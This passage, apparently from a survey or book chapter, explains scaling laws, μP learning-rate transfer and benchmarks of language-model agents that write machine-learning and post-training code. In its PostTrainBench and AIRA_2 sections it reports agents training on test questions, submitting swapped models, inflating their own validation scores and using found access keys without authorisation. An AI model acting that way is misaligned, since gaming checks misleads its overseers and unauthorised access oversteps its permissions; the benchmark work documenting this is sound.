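where L is the model's loss (its average error in predicting text), N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text. The developers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the small runs.

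Suppose there is so much text that the last term hardly matters, and that models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights have losses of 3.7, 2.7 and 2.2. These losses fit a curve with E = 1.7, in which the rest of the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, from 2.0 to 1.0 to 0.5. The formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for a model with 10 billion weights. Since the compute needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, developers can also use the formula to decide whether to put their available compute into a larger model or more text.

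Such predictions can fail if the trend changes at larger sizes, or if some of the small models had poor settings. A scaling law for the loss also does not give the learning rate for the large model. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate changes with its width, the number of units in each layer. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), it changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. At the best rate for the narrowest network, the widest either performed very badly or failed to train.

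This happens because each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. At first, the weights are random and their contributions partly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of the width. But a training step moves the weights in a coordinated way, so its effect on the sum grows in proportion to the width. A step size that suits a narrow network is therefore much too large for a wide one.

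The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this. With the Adam optimizer, it sets the learning rate for the weights between hidden layers to

η = η₀ · n₀/n

where η₀ is the best rate for a small network of width n₀, and n is the width of the large one. If 0.001 works best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 4,096 is one sixteenth of that, or 0.0000625. The input and output layers have their own rules, and so do the sizes of the initial weights. Correcting only the learning rate is not enough.

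The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The researchers tried 467 randomly chosen combinations of settings on a model with 40 million weights, then used the best combination to train the large model. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

The resulting model did better than the original GPT-3 of the same size, and about as well as one twice as large. But this comparison does not isolate the benefit of tuning, because the new model also represented word positions differently and used more precise arithmetic. When the researchers retrained the original for comparison, they mistakenly kept the old method for positions.

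Other developers have since used the same approach. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that, for an image generator with 18 billion weights, tuning on a model a hundredth of the size used 14.5% as much compute as one full training run. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), tuning the learning rate on a smaller model reduced the compute needed from an estimated 22.3 GPU-hours to 5.1, including 3.2 for a single check at full size.

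Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, do not transfer because they depend on the amount of data as well as model size. *Tensor Programs V* therefore warns that the method may not be enough for further training on small datasets. More recent work, such as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), extends learning-rate transfer to post-training, which teaches a language model to follow instructions and solve tasks.

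Developers can still use conventional AutoML methods, such as Bayesian optimization or Hyperband, to tune a small model as a guide to a large one. But people decide which settings to tune and how small the model can be before its results stop being a good guide.

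## Language-model agents that write machine-learning programs, 2023 to 2026

In conventional AutoML, people listed the options in advance, and the search could return only combinations of them. Language models that write code removed the need for a list. A candidate can now be any program the model can write, including one with a feature or training trick that no developer anticipated.

Language models first automated single steps. In CAAFE, published in 2023 by Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, who also developed TabPFN, a language model writes code for new features. Later agents write the whole program, from loading the data to saving the predictions. On KKBOX's customer records, such an agent could convert dates into elapsed days, as the winner of the competition did, even if nobody had programmed that conversion as an option. It would still predict the labels and optimise for the scoring formula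 that the organisers had chosen.

### AIDE: a tree of programs

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe one of the first of these agents, which the company Weco AI released in April 2024. AIDE looks for the Python script with the best validation score. The language model writes the scripts, while a few fixed rules determine which script it works on next. AIDE stores every attempt in a tree, where each script branches off the one it modifies. The rules are:

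1. **Draft.** Until there are enough first attempts, ask the model for a short plan and a complete program that carries it out.
2. **Run.** Execute each new program, which trains a machine-learning model and reports its validation score.
3. **Debug.** If a program crashed, show the language model the code and the error message and ask for a repair. Give up after a fixed number of repairs.
4. **Improve.** Otherwise, take the best working program and ask for exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that the new score measures the effect of that change.

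Suppose AIDE is writing a script to predict churn and the score is log loss, so lower is better. The first draft scores 0.12, the second crashes and the third scores 0.15. AIDE repairs the second, which then scores 0.14, and then works on improving the first. Converting dates into elapsed days lowers the loss from 0.12 to 0.10, so the new version becomes the starting point. Replacing the decision trees with a neural network raises the loss to 0.13, so AIDE returns to the version that scored 0.10 and tries a different change. When time runs out, it returns the script with the best validation score.

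Each prompt contains a summary of the ideas tried and their scores, plus a short preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names. The summary replaces the full record of earlier attempts, which would eventually exceed the amount of text the model can process.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the enormous number of possible programs is manageable because the language model knows enough to propose mostly sensible ones. They tested AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data. On average, it beat 51% of the human competitors, compared with 41% for a person working with ChatGPT and 35% for H2O, a conventional AutoML system. But H2O had only ten minutes to search in each competition, so the comparison is weak evidence that writing code beats searching a fixed space. AIDE's results ranged from beating 13% of competitors to beating 92%.

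### MLE-bench: 75 competitions with human leaderboards

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. The OpenAI team started from 5,673 completed competitions, excluded the less carefully vetted ones organised by Kaggle's users, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. They rated 22 of the final 75 as easy, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. They estimated that 38 would take two to ten hours and 15 would take more than ten.

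Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases the team held back part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set. An agent receives the medal that its test score would have earned on the original leaderboard. With 575 teams, as in the KKBOX competition, bronze goes to the top 100 and silver to the top 50. With 1,000 teams or more, bronze goes to the top 10%. The main result is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn any medal. A rate of 100% would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions.

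Each run lasts up to 24 hours on a machine with 36 processor cores and one GPU. The agent can check that its file of predictions is valid, but it does not learn its test score. It may not look up solutions online, and its predictions must come from a separate machine-learning model, not from the language model's own memory. The agents have one advantage over the human competitors, which is that they can often use methods developed after the competition.

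In the first tests, the harness made a large difference. With GPT-4o as the language model, AIDE had a medal rate of 8.7%, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB, both general-purpose agents. The latter two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep making improvements for the full 24 hours, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview, a newer reasoning model, raised AIDE's rate to 16.9%.

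Giving the agent more hardware or time helped less. AIDE with GPT-4o did about as well without a GPU as with one or two, and the team found no run in which it used the second GPU. With 100 hours instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%.

Repeated attempts helped much more. The team measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts earns a medal. If an agent has earned a medal in c of its n runs on a competition, then

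pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent with medals in 2 of 16 runs has a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@8 of 77%. For AIDE with o1-preview, the average over all competitions rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. But a user who could submit only one of the eight results would need to know which one was good, and pass@8 leaves that problem out.

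### MLE-STAR: looking up models and rewriting one part at a time

AIDE relies on what the language model remembers, and language models tend to suggest familiar methods. For image classification, AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a type of network from 2015. Its changes can also jump from one part of the program to another before it has explored any part thoroughly. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, tried to fix both problems with an agent developed at Google Cloud:

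1. Search the web for four models that suit the task, along with example code. Write and run a script for each, then combine the best with the next best for as long as the validation score improves.
2. Carry out an ablation study, which removes or alters one part of the script at a time, to find the part that affects the score most.
3. Rewrite only that part, in four different ways, and keep the best version if it beats the current script. Do steps 2 and 3 four times.
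4. Run the whole process twice in parallel, then try several ways of combining the two resulting programs.

Nam and colleagues tested MLE-STAR on the 22 easy competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR's medal rate was 43.9% and AIDE's was 25.8%. Without its final step, MLE-STAR still reached 37.9%, so most of the gain came from the earlier steps. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system reached 63.6%. Changing the model therefore added about as much as replacing AIDE with MLE-STAR. The paper's headline comparison, from 25.8% to 63.6%, combines the two effects.

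The language models also wrote programs that ran without errors but were wrong. In the Spaceship Titanic competition, one script built features from the column it was supposed to predict. Its validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but its test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%, because the test data do not include that column. In a competition on transparent conductors, the model loaded the main table and ignored the files describing the materials' geometry. MLE-STAR therefore uses additional language-model agents to check each script for leaked answers and to check the first solution for unused data.

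### The rise in the medal rate, and how far to trust it

Developers submit their results on all 75 competitions to a public leaderboard. The table shows some of the best entries over time.

| Date | Agent | Language model | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% |
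| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models from three companies | 77.8% |

The benchmark's maintainers marked Disarray's entry for known leakage, which they do when developers report that their agent used leaked test answers. In four of the 75 competitions, the files given to the agent reveal the answers. In a competition on locating smartphones, for example, the test folder contains the log of a reference receiver that recorded the true route. Four competitions can add at most 5.3 percentage points to the medal rate, so they cannot account for all of Disarray's 16-point lead over MLEvolve. The rest may come from combining several language models or from leaks that the maintainers have not listed. Until someone repeats the run on repaired competitions, MLEvolve's 61% is the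 safer figure for early 2026. *MARS* (2026), which describes an agent by some of MLE-STAR's developers, reports a similar 62.7% with two GPUs instead of one.

Other faults make competitions harder than they should be. A chemistry competition lacks the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which Kaggle had supplied. The maintainers have postponed the repairs so that existing entries remain valid. Since all 75 competitions are public, language models' training data may also include discussions of the winning solutions.

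Testing an agent three times on all 75 competitions takes 5,400 hours of GPU time, so many later studies use smaller sets. On the 22 easy competitions, AIDE with o1-preview reached a medal rate of about 36% in 2024, and MLEvolve reached 80.3% in February 2026. The best rate in the later *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) was 77.3%, which GPT-5.6 Sol reached in 12-hour runs, so the easy set shows no clear progress since February. Scores on it may have little room left to rise. In three of the 22 competitions, the top and median human scores are so close that luck could decide who gets a medal.

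Du and colleagues also trained a much smaller language model, with 35 billion weights, for this work. Imitating general coding sessions raised its medal rate from 37.9% to 47.0%, and then imitating recorded machine-learning projects by stronger models raised it to 62.1%. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model after every experiment instead of only at the end of a run. A crash caused by the model earned −1, a bronze or silver medal about 1, and a gold medal about 2. Reinforcement learning raised the medal rate to 72.7%, the same as that of the much larger Kimi K3 in the same harness. The team had removed from the training data competitions that overlapped with the test.

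### The same model in different harnesses

Most entries on the leaderboard differ in both language model and harness, and some also differ in hardware and running time. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) varied only the harness. They used 30 of the 75 competitions, mostly of medium difficulty, and gave every agent one GPU, 12 processor cores and 24 hours. Most of their experiments used GLM 5.2, a model with public weights.

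The study first compared two ways of connecting the language model to the computer. In the chat version, as in AIDE, the model receives a description of the task and a preview of the data, and returns a complete script. The harness runs the script and sends back any errors. In the coding-agent version, the model can open files, run commands and test pieces of code itself. Both versions had six hours to produce one submission. Direct access to files and code had by far the largest effect in the study, and it helped weaker models too.

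Next, they let the coding agent produce a series of solutions over 24 hours, with written notes on earlier solutions available in three of the four strategies:

- **Chain:** always continue from the latest solution.
- **Greedy:** always continue from the solution with the best validation score.
- **UCB1:** balance good scores against unexplored alternatives.
- **Independent attempts:** start from nothing each time, and submit the solution with the best validation score.

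UCB1 continues from the solution with the highest value of

r + 0.75 · √(ln(N + 1) / (k + 1))

where N is the number of solutions so far and k is the number of attempts that have started directly from this one. The term r is the rank of the best score found on this solution's branch, scaled so that 1 is the best and 0 the worst. Suppose there are nine solutions. The best has r = 1 and five direct follow-ups, so its value is 1.46. Another has r = 0.6 and no follow-ups, so its value is 1.74, and UCB1 tries it next.

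The choice of search strategy made little difference. Brilliantov and colleagues measured the average share of human entries that each strategy beat. The largest difference was between UCB1, at 66.9%, and independent attempts, at 64.2%. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to 6.6 points, so it could be due to chance, but better search may also give a modest benefit.

The simplest agent, Malena, has no search strategy. It runs as one long session in which the model chooses what to try, and the harness only prompts it to continue if it stops early. Malena's medal rate was 59.4%, which was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than with the four search strategies, and each difference was statistically significant. Malena benefited from a tool that reports the remaining time and the state of the hardware. In a version without background jobs, removing this tool lowered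 the medal rate from 62.1% to 50.6%.

Adding more agents did not help either. On 14 competitions, Malena alone had a medal rate of 55.7%. Encouraging it to delegate work to helpers gave 45.2%, and running three copies in parallel gave 52.4%, but neither difference from Malena alone was significant. Three copies that could message each other did significantly worse, at 33.3%. The three copies had to share one machine, so a team with more hardware might do better.

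Finally, after repairing the four faulty competitions in their set, Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published harnesses. MLEvolve searches a tree of complete scripts. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and tests each one separately. AiScientist has one agent that logs its work and can call on helpers. ScienceFlow runs several workers in parallel. The table shows the medal rates.

| Language model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
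|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

No harness had a significantly higher medal rate than Malena with any of the models. The differences between language models were larger than most differences between harnesses. With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, however, MLEvolve beat 42.9% of human entries on average, significantly more than Malena's 32.4%. This supports the team's explanation that harnesses make up for abilities that weaker models lack and stronger models have acquired in training.

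Records of the runs fit this explanation. With strong models, Malena usually built one general program for the task and then varied it, reusing its data-loading code and partly trained models. Without instructions about the order of the search, it started by working on all parts of the program and later concentrated on combining models, much as a human competitor would.

Letting the model work in one long session costs more because it reprocesses the whole history at every step. With GLM 5.2, language-model fees were about $12 per run for Malena and $2 for AiScientist. Renting the GPU for the day would add $24 to $85 to either.

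Caution is needed mainly because Malena is the team's own agent and details of the setup affect the results. With DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoning at maximum length, MLEvolve earned no medals in ten competitions. At medium length, it had time to try more than three times as many scripts, and its medal rate rose to 25%. The team used medium length for this model but kept the maximum for the others. They also repaired several faults in the other harnesses and tried different settings for three of them.

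Du and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They ran large models both in their own harness and in Claude Code or Codex, which are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3% in their harness and 72.7% in a general agent, GLM-5.3 scored 72.7% in their harness and 77.3% in a general agent, and Kimi K3 scored 72.7% in both. In 2024 AIDE had easily beaten the general-purpose agents, but by late 2026 a specialised harness no longer had a consistent advantage with strong models.

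Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, had found that the design of the search mattered. They combined three search strategies with different sets of operators, the instructions for drafting, repairing and improving a program. The best combination raised the medal rate on the 22 easy competitions from 39.6% to 47.7%, and the effect of a strategy depended on the operators used with it. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, these agents were of AIDE's type, in which the model writes code through a chat interface and the harness runs it. The two findings are therefore compatible, because a search designed by people can help a model that only writes scripts but add little to one that can run its own experiments.

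The best search strategy may depend on the task. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. A simple greedy search came close to the best tree search, and both were well ahead of the rest. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements were easy to find, and broader searches where they were rare. A seventh agent, which started with greedy search and broadened it when progress stalled, beat all six. But the benchmark's developers designed that agent after seeing this pattern, so the evidence for it is preliminary.

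### The submission an agent chooses and the best one it has

An agent that produces many submissions has to choose one without knowing the test scores. As in any search, the candidate with the best validation score may owe it partly to luck. *AIRA_2* (2026), a follow-up by Toledo's group, reports that the medal rate in the group's earlier experiments would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had chosen by test score. It attributes the gap partly to agents using the same validation data to guide the search and to pick the winner. The other cause it gives is that agents report their own validation scores, which they can inflate by changing how they measure them.

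Brilliantov and colleagues measured the gap for each way of running the coding agent. The figures are the average percentages of human entries beaten.

| Method | Chosen submission | Best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The best of the independent attempts was almost as good as Malena's best submission. By this measure, nearly all of Malena's advantage over them came from better choices of which program to submit, rather than from finding better programs. The published harnesses also chose poorly among their results. With GLM 5.2, always submitting the best result would have raised MLEvolve's medal rate from 39.2% to 50.0%, but Malena's only from 62.5% to 65.0%.

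A likely reason is that independent attempts split the data into training and validation sets differently. One program might score 92% on an easy validation set and another 90% on a hard one. The agent would choose the first, even if the second would do better on the test. Malena tends to use the same validation set throughout, so its scores are comparable.

Brilliantov and colleagues gave all the independent attempts a common starting program with a fixed validation method. In 12-hour runs, this reduced the gap from 5.4 to 2.0 points. But the best submissions got worse, beating 63.3% of human entries instead of 68.0%, perhaps because the attempts were less varied. The submissions the agent chose were no better than before.

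### Medical images and scarce labels

Agents have done much worse outside MLE-bench. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models on 20 tasks from medical imaging competitions. The tasks, such as outlining structures in scans or improving image quality, involve large, complex images, long training runs and specialised data preparation. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, below practically every human entry.

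The first version of *ReX-MLE* (December 2025) lists typical failures: agents stopped training too early, misjudged their computing resources, prepared the images wrongly or evaluated their programs in invalid ways. The tests predate models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and all three agents were specialised harnesses of the kind that general coding agents have since matched on MLE-bench. The results show that success on Kaggle's more common tasks did not carry over to medical imaging in 2025, but they do not show whether that is still true.

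Most competitions in MLE-bench also supply thousands of labelled examples or more. In medicine or ecology, labels are often scarce because an expert has to examine every image. To compensate, semi-supervised learning also uses unlabelled examples. One such method trains a model on the few labels, uses it to label the remaining images, and then retrains it on the labels it was most confident about.

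In *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs for semi-supervised learning. The study used six image datasets, each with two amounts of labelled data, ranging from one to 80 examples per class. In 8 of these 12 settings, the agents' best program was more accurate than the best of six human-designed methods. The largest lead, almost 22 percentage points, was in judging the severity of an eye disease from photographs of the retina. The winning program compared each image with similar labelled images, without training a new classifier, and used the natural order of the disease's stages.

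However, Lin and colleagues identified the best programs by their test scores. With so few labels, an agent has to choose using either a tiny validation set or statistics that need no labels. The chosen program was up to 47 percentage points less accurate than the best one, again on the retina images. The gap reached 43 points among the human-designed methods, so the problem is not specific to agents. But agents can make it worse, because the gap can grow with the number of programs they write.

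Accuracy in these tests differed little between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, or among greedy search, tree search and evolution. Evolution tried a wider variety of methods than greedy search, but this did not consistently lead to more accurate programs. Keeping back half of the labels for choosing between programs helped in some cases. With most ways of using those labels, accuracy on the retina images rose by more than 20 points, even though the programs had only half as many labels to learn from. On datasets where the label-free statistics already worked well, keeping back labels usually lowered accuracy by a few points.

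Lin and colleagues also tried the agents on two problems from ecology, detecting fish and antelope in images. With 10% of the labelled fish data, the agents did almost as well as a system that ecologists had trained on all of it. With 20% of the antelope data, they did no better than the experts' method with equally few labels, and worse than the experts' full system. On both problems, agents without access to the unlabelled images did about as well as agents that had them.

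## Agents that train and improve language models, 2024 to 2026

The agents in the previous section trained models to classify images or predict what customers will do. Researchers have also given agents the work of AI companies, which is to make language models better or cheaper to train. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an early test of this, RE-Bench, in November 2024. It has seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a language model's fine-tuning script without changing the result. METR compared agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

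With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours split across several attempts, and only the best attempt counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested code much faster than people, but they gained little from extra time.

The agents in these results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now several generations old, and newer agents have kept improving a language model for four days. METR has since turned to measuring what people achieve with AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because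 every participant had AI help, the study measures the progress from one model to the next, not the benefit of using AI at all.

### AlphaEvolve: a small saving on very large training runs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, evolves programs as AutoML-Zero did, but Gemini language models propose the changes. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The software then repeats three steps:

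1. Pick an earlier program, and show it to the language model together with a few other good ones and their scores.
2. Ask the model for specific edits, and apply them.
3. Run and score the new program, and store it so that later rounds can build on it.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini. Much of that training consists of multiplying large matrices, which the chips do in small tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing it. The rule made one important multiplication routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine therefore took up only about 5% of the training time. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve cut such tuning from months of engineers' work to days.

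Saving 1% on a training run of that size is worth a lot of money but hardly changes the pace of AI progress. The result matters more as an early case of a language model improving the training of its successors in production. People chose the routine and defined the score, which was unusually easy to trust because engineers can time a routine exactly and check that its output is still correct.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

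In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a very simple version of automated research. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it for a fixed time, and keeps the change if the model predicts held-out text better. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another. The loop resembles AIDE's greedy search, but the program it improves is a language model's training script.

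*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned Karpathy's set-up into a benchmark with nine goals. They include using as few weights as possible and reducing the time, text or memory needed for training. The resulting model must still predict text about as well as the original, scoring below 1.05 bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Each search may run 100 experiments of up to ten minutes on one GPU.

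The table shows some of the results with Claude Opus 5. Each figure comes from a search for that goal. Sequential search, the basic loop, changes one thing at a time and keeps what works. AutoScientists coordinates a team of agents, and GEAR evolves a population of programs. TPE, the Bayesian method from Auto-WEKA, can only adjust a fixed list of hyperparameters.

| Method | Weights (millions) | Training text (millions of tokens) | Training time (seconds) | Peak memory (GiB) |
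|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 50.3 | 399 | 600 | 44.0 |
| AutoScientists | 13.9 | 185 | 240 | 0.5 |
| Sequential search | 15.2 | 152 | 210 | 0.6 |
| GEAR | 13.2 | 164 | 270 | 0.4 |
| TPE | 26.4 | 388 | 510 | 5.9 |

All the agents did much better than TPE with the same number of experiments. This is better evidence for the value of writing code than AIDE's lopsided comparison with H2O. Still, the goals favour agents, because several reward changes to the model's structure that no list of hyperparameters contains. For example, one search replaced the starting program's eight layers, which had separate weights, with a single layer applied eight times, and added learned factors that control how much each pass changes the result. Researchers were already studying similar "looped" models, but set these factors differently.

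As on MLE-bench, elaborate harnesses had no consistent advantage. Sequential search came second overall with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AutoScientists came first with Opus 5 but fifth out of six with GPT-6 Astra, where it used only 30 of its 100 experiments on average.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether improvements found in ten-minute runs last by training six of the winning programs for an hour each. After 30 minutes, one of GEAR's programs had reached a quality that the original program needed 76% more text to reach. But the original overtook it after about 51 minutes and was ahead of all six by the end of the hour. The winning programs were tuned to short runs. The GEAR program's learning rate, for instance, had fallen almost to zero after 27 minutes, so it learned little from then on.

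The ideas in these programs may outlast the programs themselves. An agent that was given a list of the discoveries and could run hour-long experiments produced a model of the original size that scored 0.911 bits per byte, compared with 0.930 for the original program. However, the team compared this model only with the original program, and a new search without the list might also have found improvements.

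Human researchers also carry experience from one project to the next, while most tests of agents start each task afresh. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) let five agents keep their files and history across a series of related machine-learning tasks. All five found good solutions sooner than when they started from nothing. After a quarter of the 30 minutes allowed for each task, they scored 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than they did without that experience. By the end the difference was 1.2 points, so experience saved time but did not reliably improve the final solutions.

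### PostTrainBench: ten hours on one GPU

Post-training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text and often continues a question instead of answering it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could post-train a model themselves. An agent receives one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours on a single GPU. It gets no training data or starter code, but it can search the web. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

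In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3, a base model with 4 billion weights, at writing short Python functions. It found a public dataset of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training on 203,178 examples. The training would have taken almost 15 hours, and it timed out. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained successfully, fixed a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, for $4.62 in language-model fees.

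The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% over all models and benchmarks, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had post-trained. Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. Much of the agents' gain over the base models therefore came from teaching the models to respond in the right form.

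Agents can sometimes train a model to outperform its official version on a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's version. But the agent trained Gemma for this one test, while Google had built a general assistant.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained. Others found access keys and used them without authorisation to generate training data with outside models. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for forbidden data and swapped models, and gave flagged runs the base model's score.

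Other groups soon tried to help the agents. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, wrote down experienced engineers' procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. With these instructions, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, still about half the official models' score. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead describes generating many post-training tasks and training better agents on recordings of agents' work on those tasks.

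### Agents that keep to their first plan

A low score can mean that an agent carried out a good plan badly or that it stuck to a bad plan. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to separate the two. It defined a strategy as the training method, the data source and the order of the stages, and counted everything else, such as the learning rate or the data format, as execution.

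Agents began training in 900 of the runs, usually several times per run. They changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of the 3,557 steps from one training attempt to the next. The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code mostly started by adjusting all of the model's weights, and Codex by training a small set of added weights, whichever benchmark they had to improve.

Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its models, to help it on three of the benchmarks. The average score rose from 33.3% to 48.6%, compared with 62.8% for the official model. Claude followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On the programming benchmark, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning, as the second agent had suggested,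 but never ran it.

The researchers also copied a half-finished run on each benchmark and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy. Every copy scored higher than its original, by up to 17.4 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its plan every time. They chose the moment and the new strategy, and tried this on only one run per benchmark, so the result shows that a better strategy existed but not that switching usually helps. They did not run this test on the newest models. In preliminary runs, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were less reliable than Opus 4.6, because their results varied widely or they trained on test questions.

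### Athanor: four agents and 104 hours

In PostTrainBench, agents train a separate specialist model for each benchmark. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the harder goal of training a single model to do well at six things: mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and carrying out household tasks in a text-based game. They also provided far more computing power. Four agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, worked as a team for 104 hours in October 2026, each with eight GPUs. The agents started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

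The agents had to maximize the model's average score on six development tests. They could use public datasets, problems they generated and answers from models they had trained, but they could not call or download any other model. People gave them no research advice. Athanor, the software around the agents, ran their training jobs, removed test questions from the datasets and scored the models outside the agents' reach. It also provided starter code for common training methods. After the campaign, the researchers used a second set of tests, unknown to the agents, that covered the same six abilities with different questions.

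The winning model went through four stages. The scores are averages on the development tests, where the base model scored 16.1 under the rules used during the campaign.

1. **Fine-tuning (49.7).** Each agent collected 300,000 to 600,000 examples covering all six abilities and trained the base model to imitate them.
2. **Reinforcement learning (61.7).** The model wrote several answers to each problem, a fixed rule scored them, and training made the better answers more likely.
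3. **Merging (65.5).** The agents averaged the weights of models that different agents had trained.
4. **Self-distillation (66.1).** The merged model answered each training problem four times. The agents kept the shortest correct answer and trained the model on the result.

During reinforcement learning, one agent examined its model's wrong answers and found that many were endless repetitions. These loops occurred under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. Five of the six tests used greedy decoding, but during training the model sampled its words at random, so it rarely fell into loops and training did nothing to discourage them.

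The agent therefore had the model write a quarter of its training answers greedily. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. Suppose two of four answers are correct and score 1, while a wrong answer and a greedy answer stuck in a loop score 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the looping answer less likely. On a small set of validation problems, the number of loops fell from 86 to 18. With this change and a new set of training problems, the model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four agents were using the method within six hours.

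The merging stage also went beyond plain averaging. For each weight, the agents computed

new weight = base + f · (merged − base)

with f between 1.2 and 1.3. The new weight lies 20% to 30% further from the base model's weight than the merged one does. This improved the model's logic at some cost to its knowledge.

After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues tested all the models again, allowing longer answers. The agents' model scored 67.3 on the development tests, compared with 15.9 for the base model and 66.5 for Alibaba's own instruction-following release. The table shows the results on the hidden tests.

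| Ability | Base model | Agents' model | Alibaba's instruct release | Alibaba's reasoning release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Programming | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
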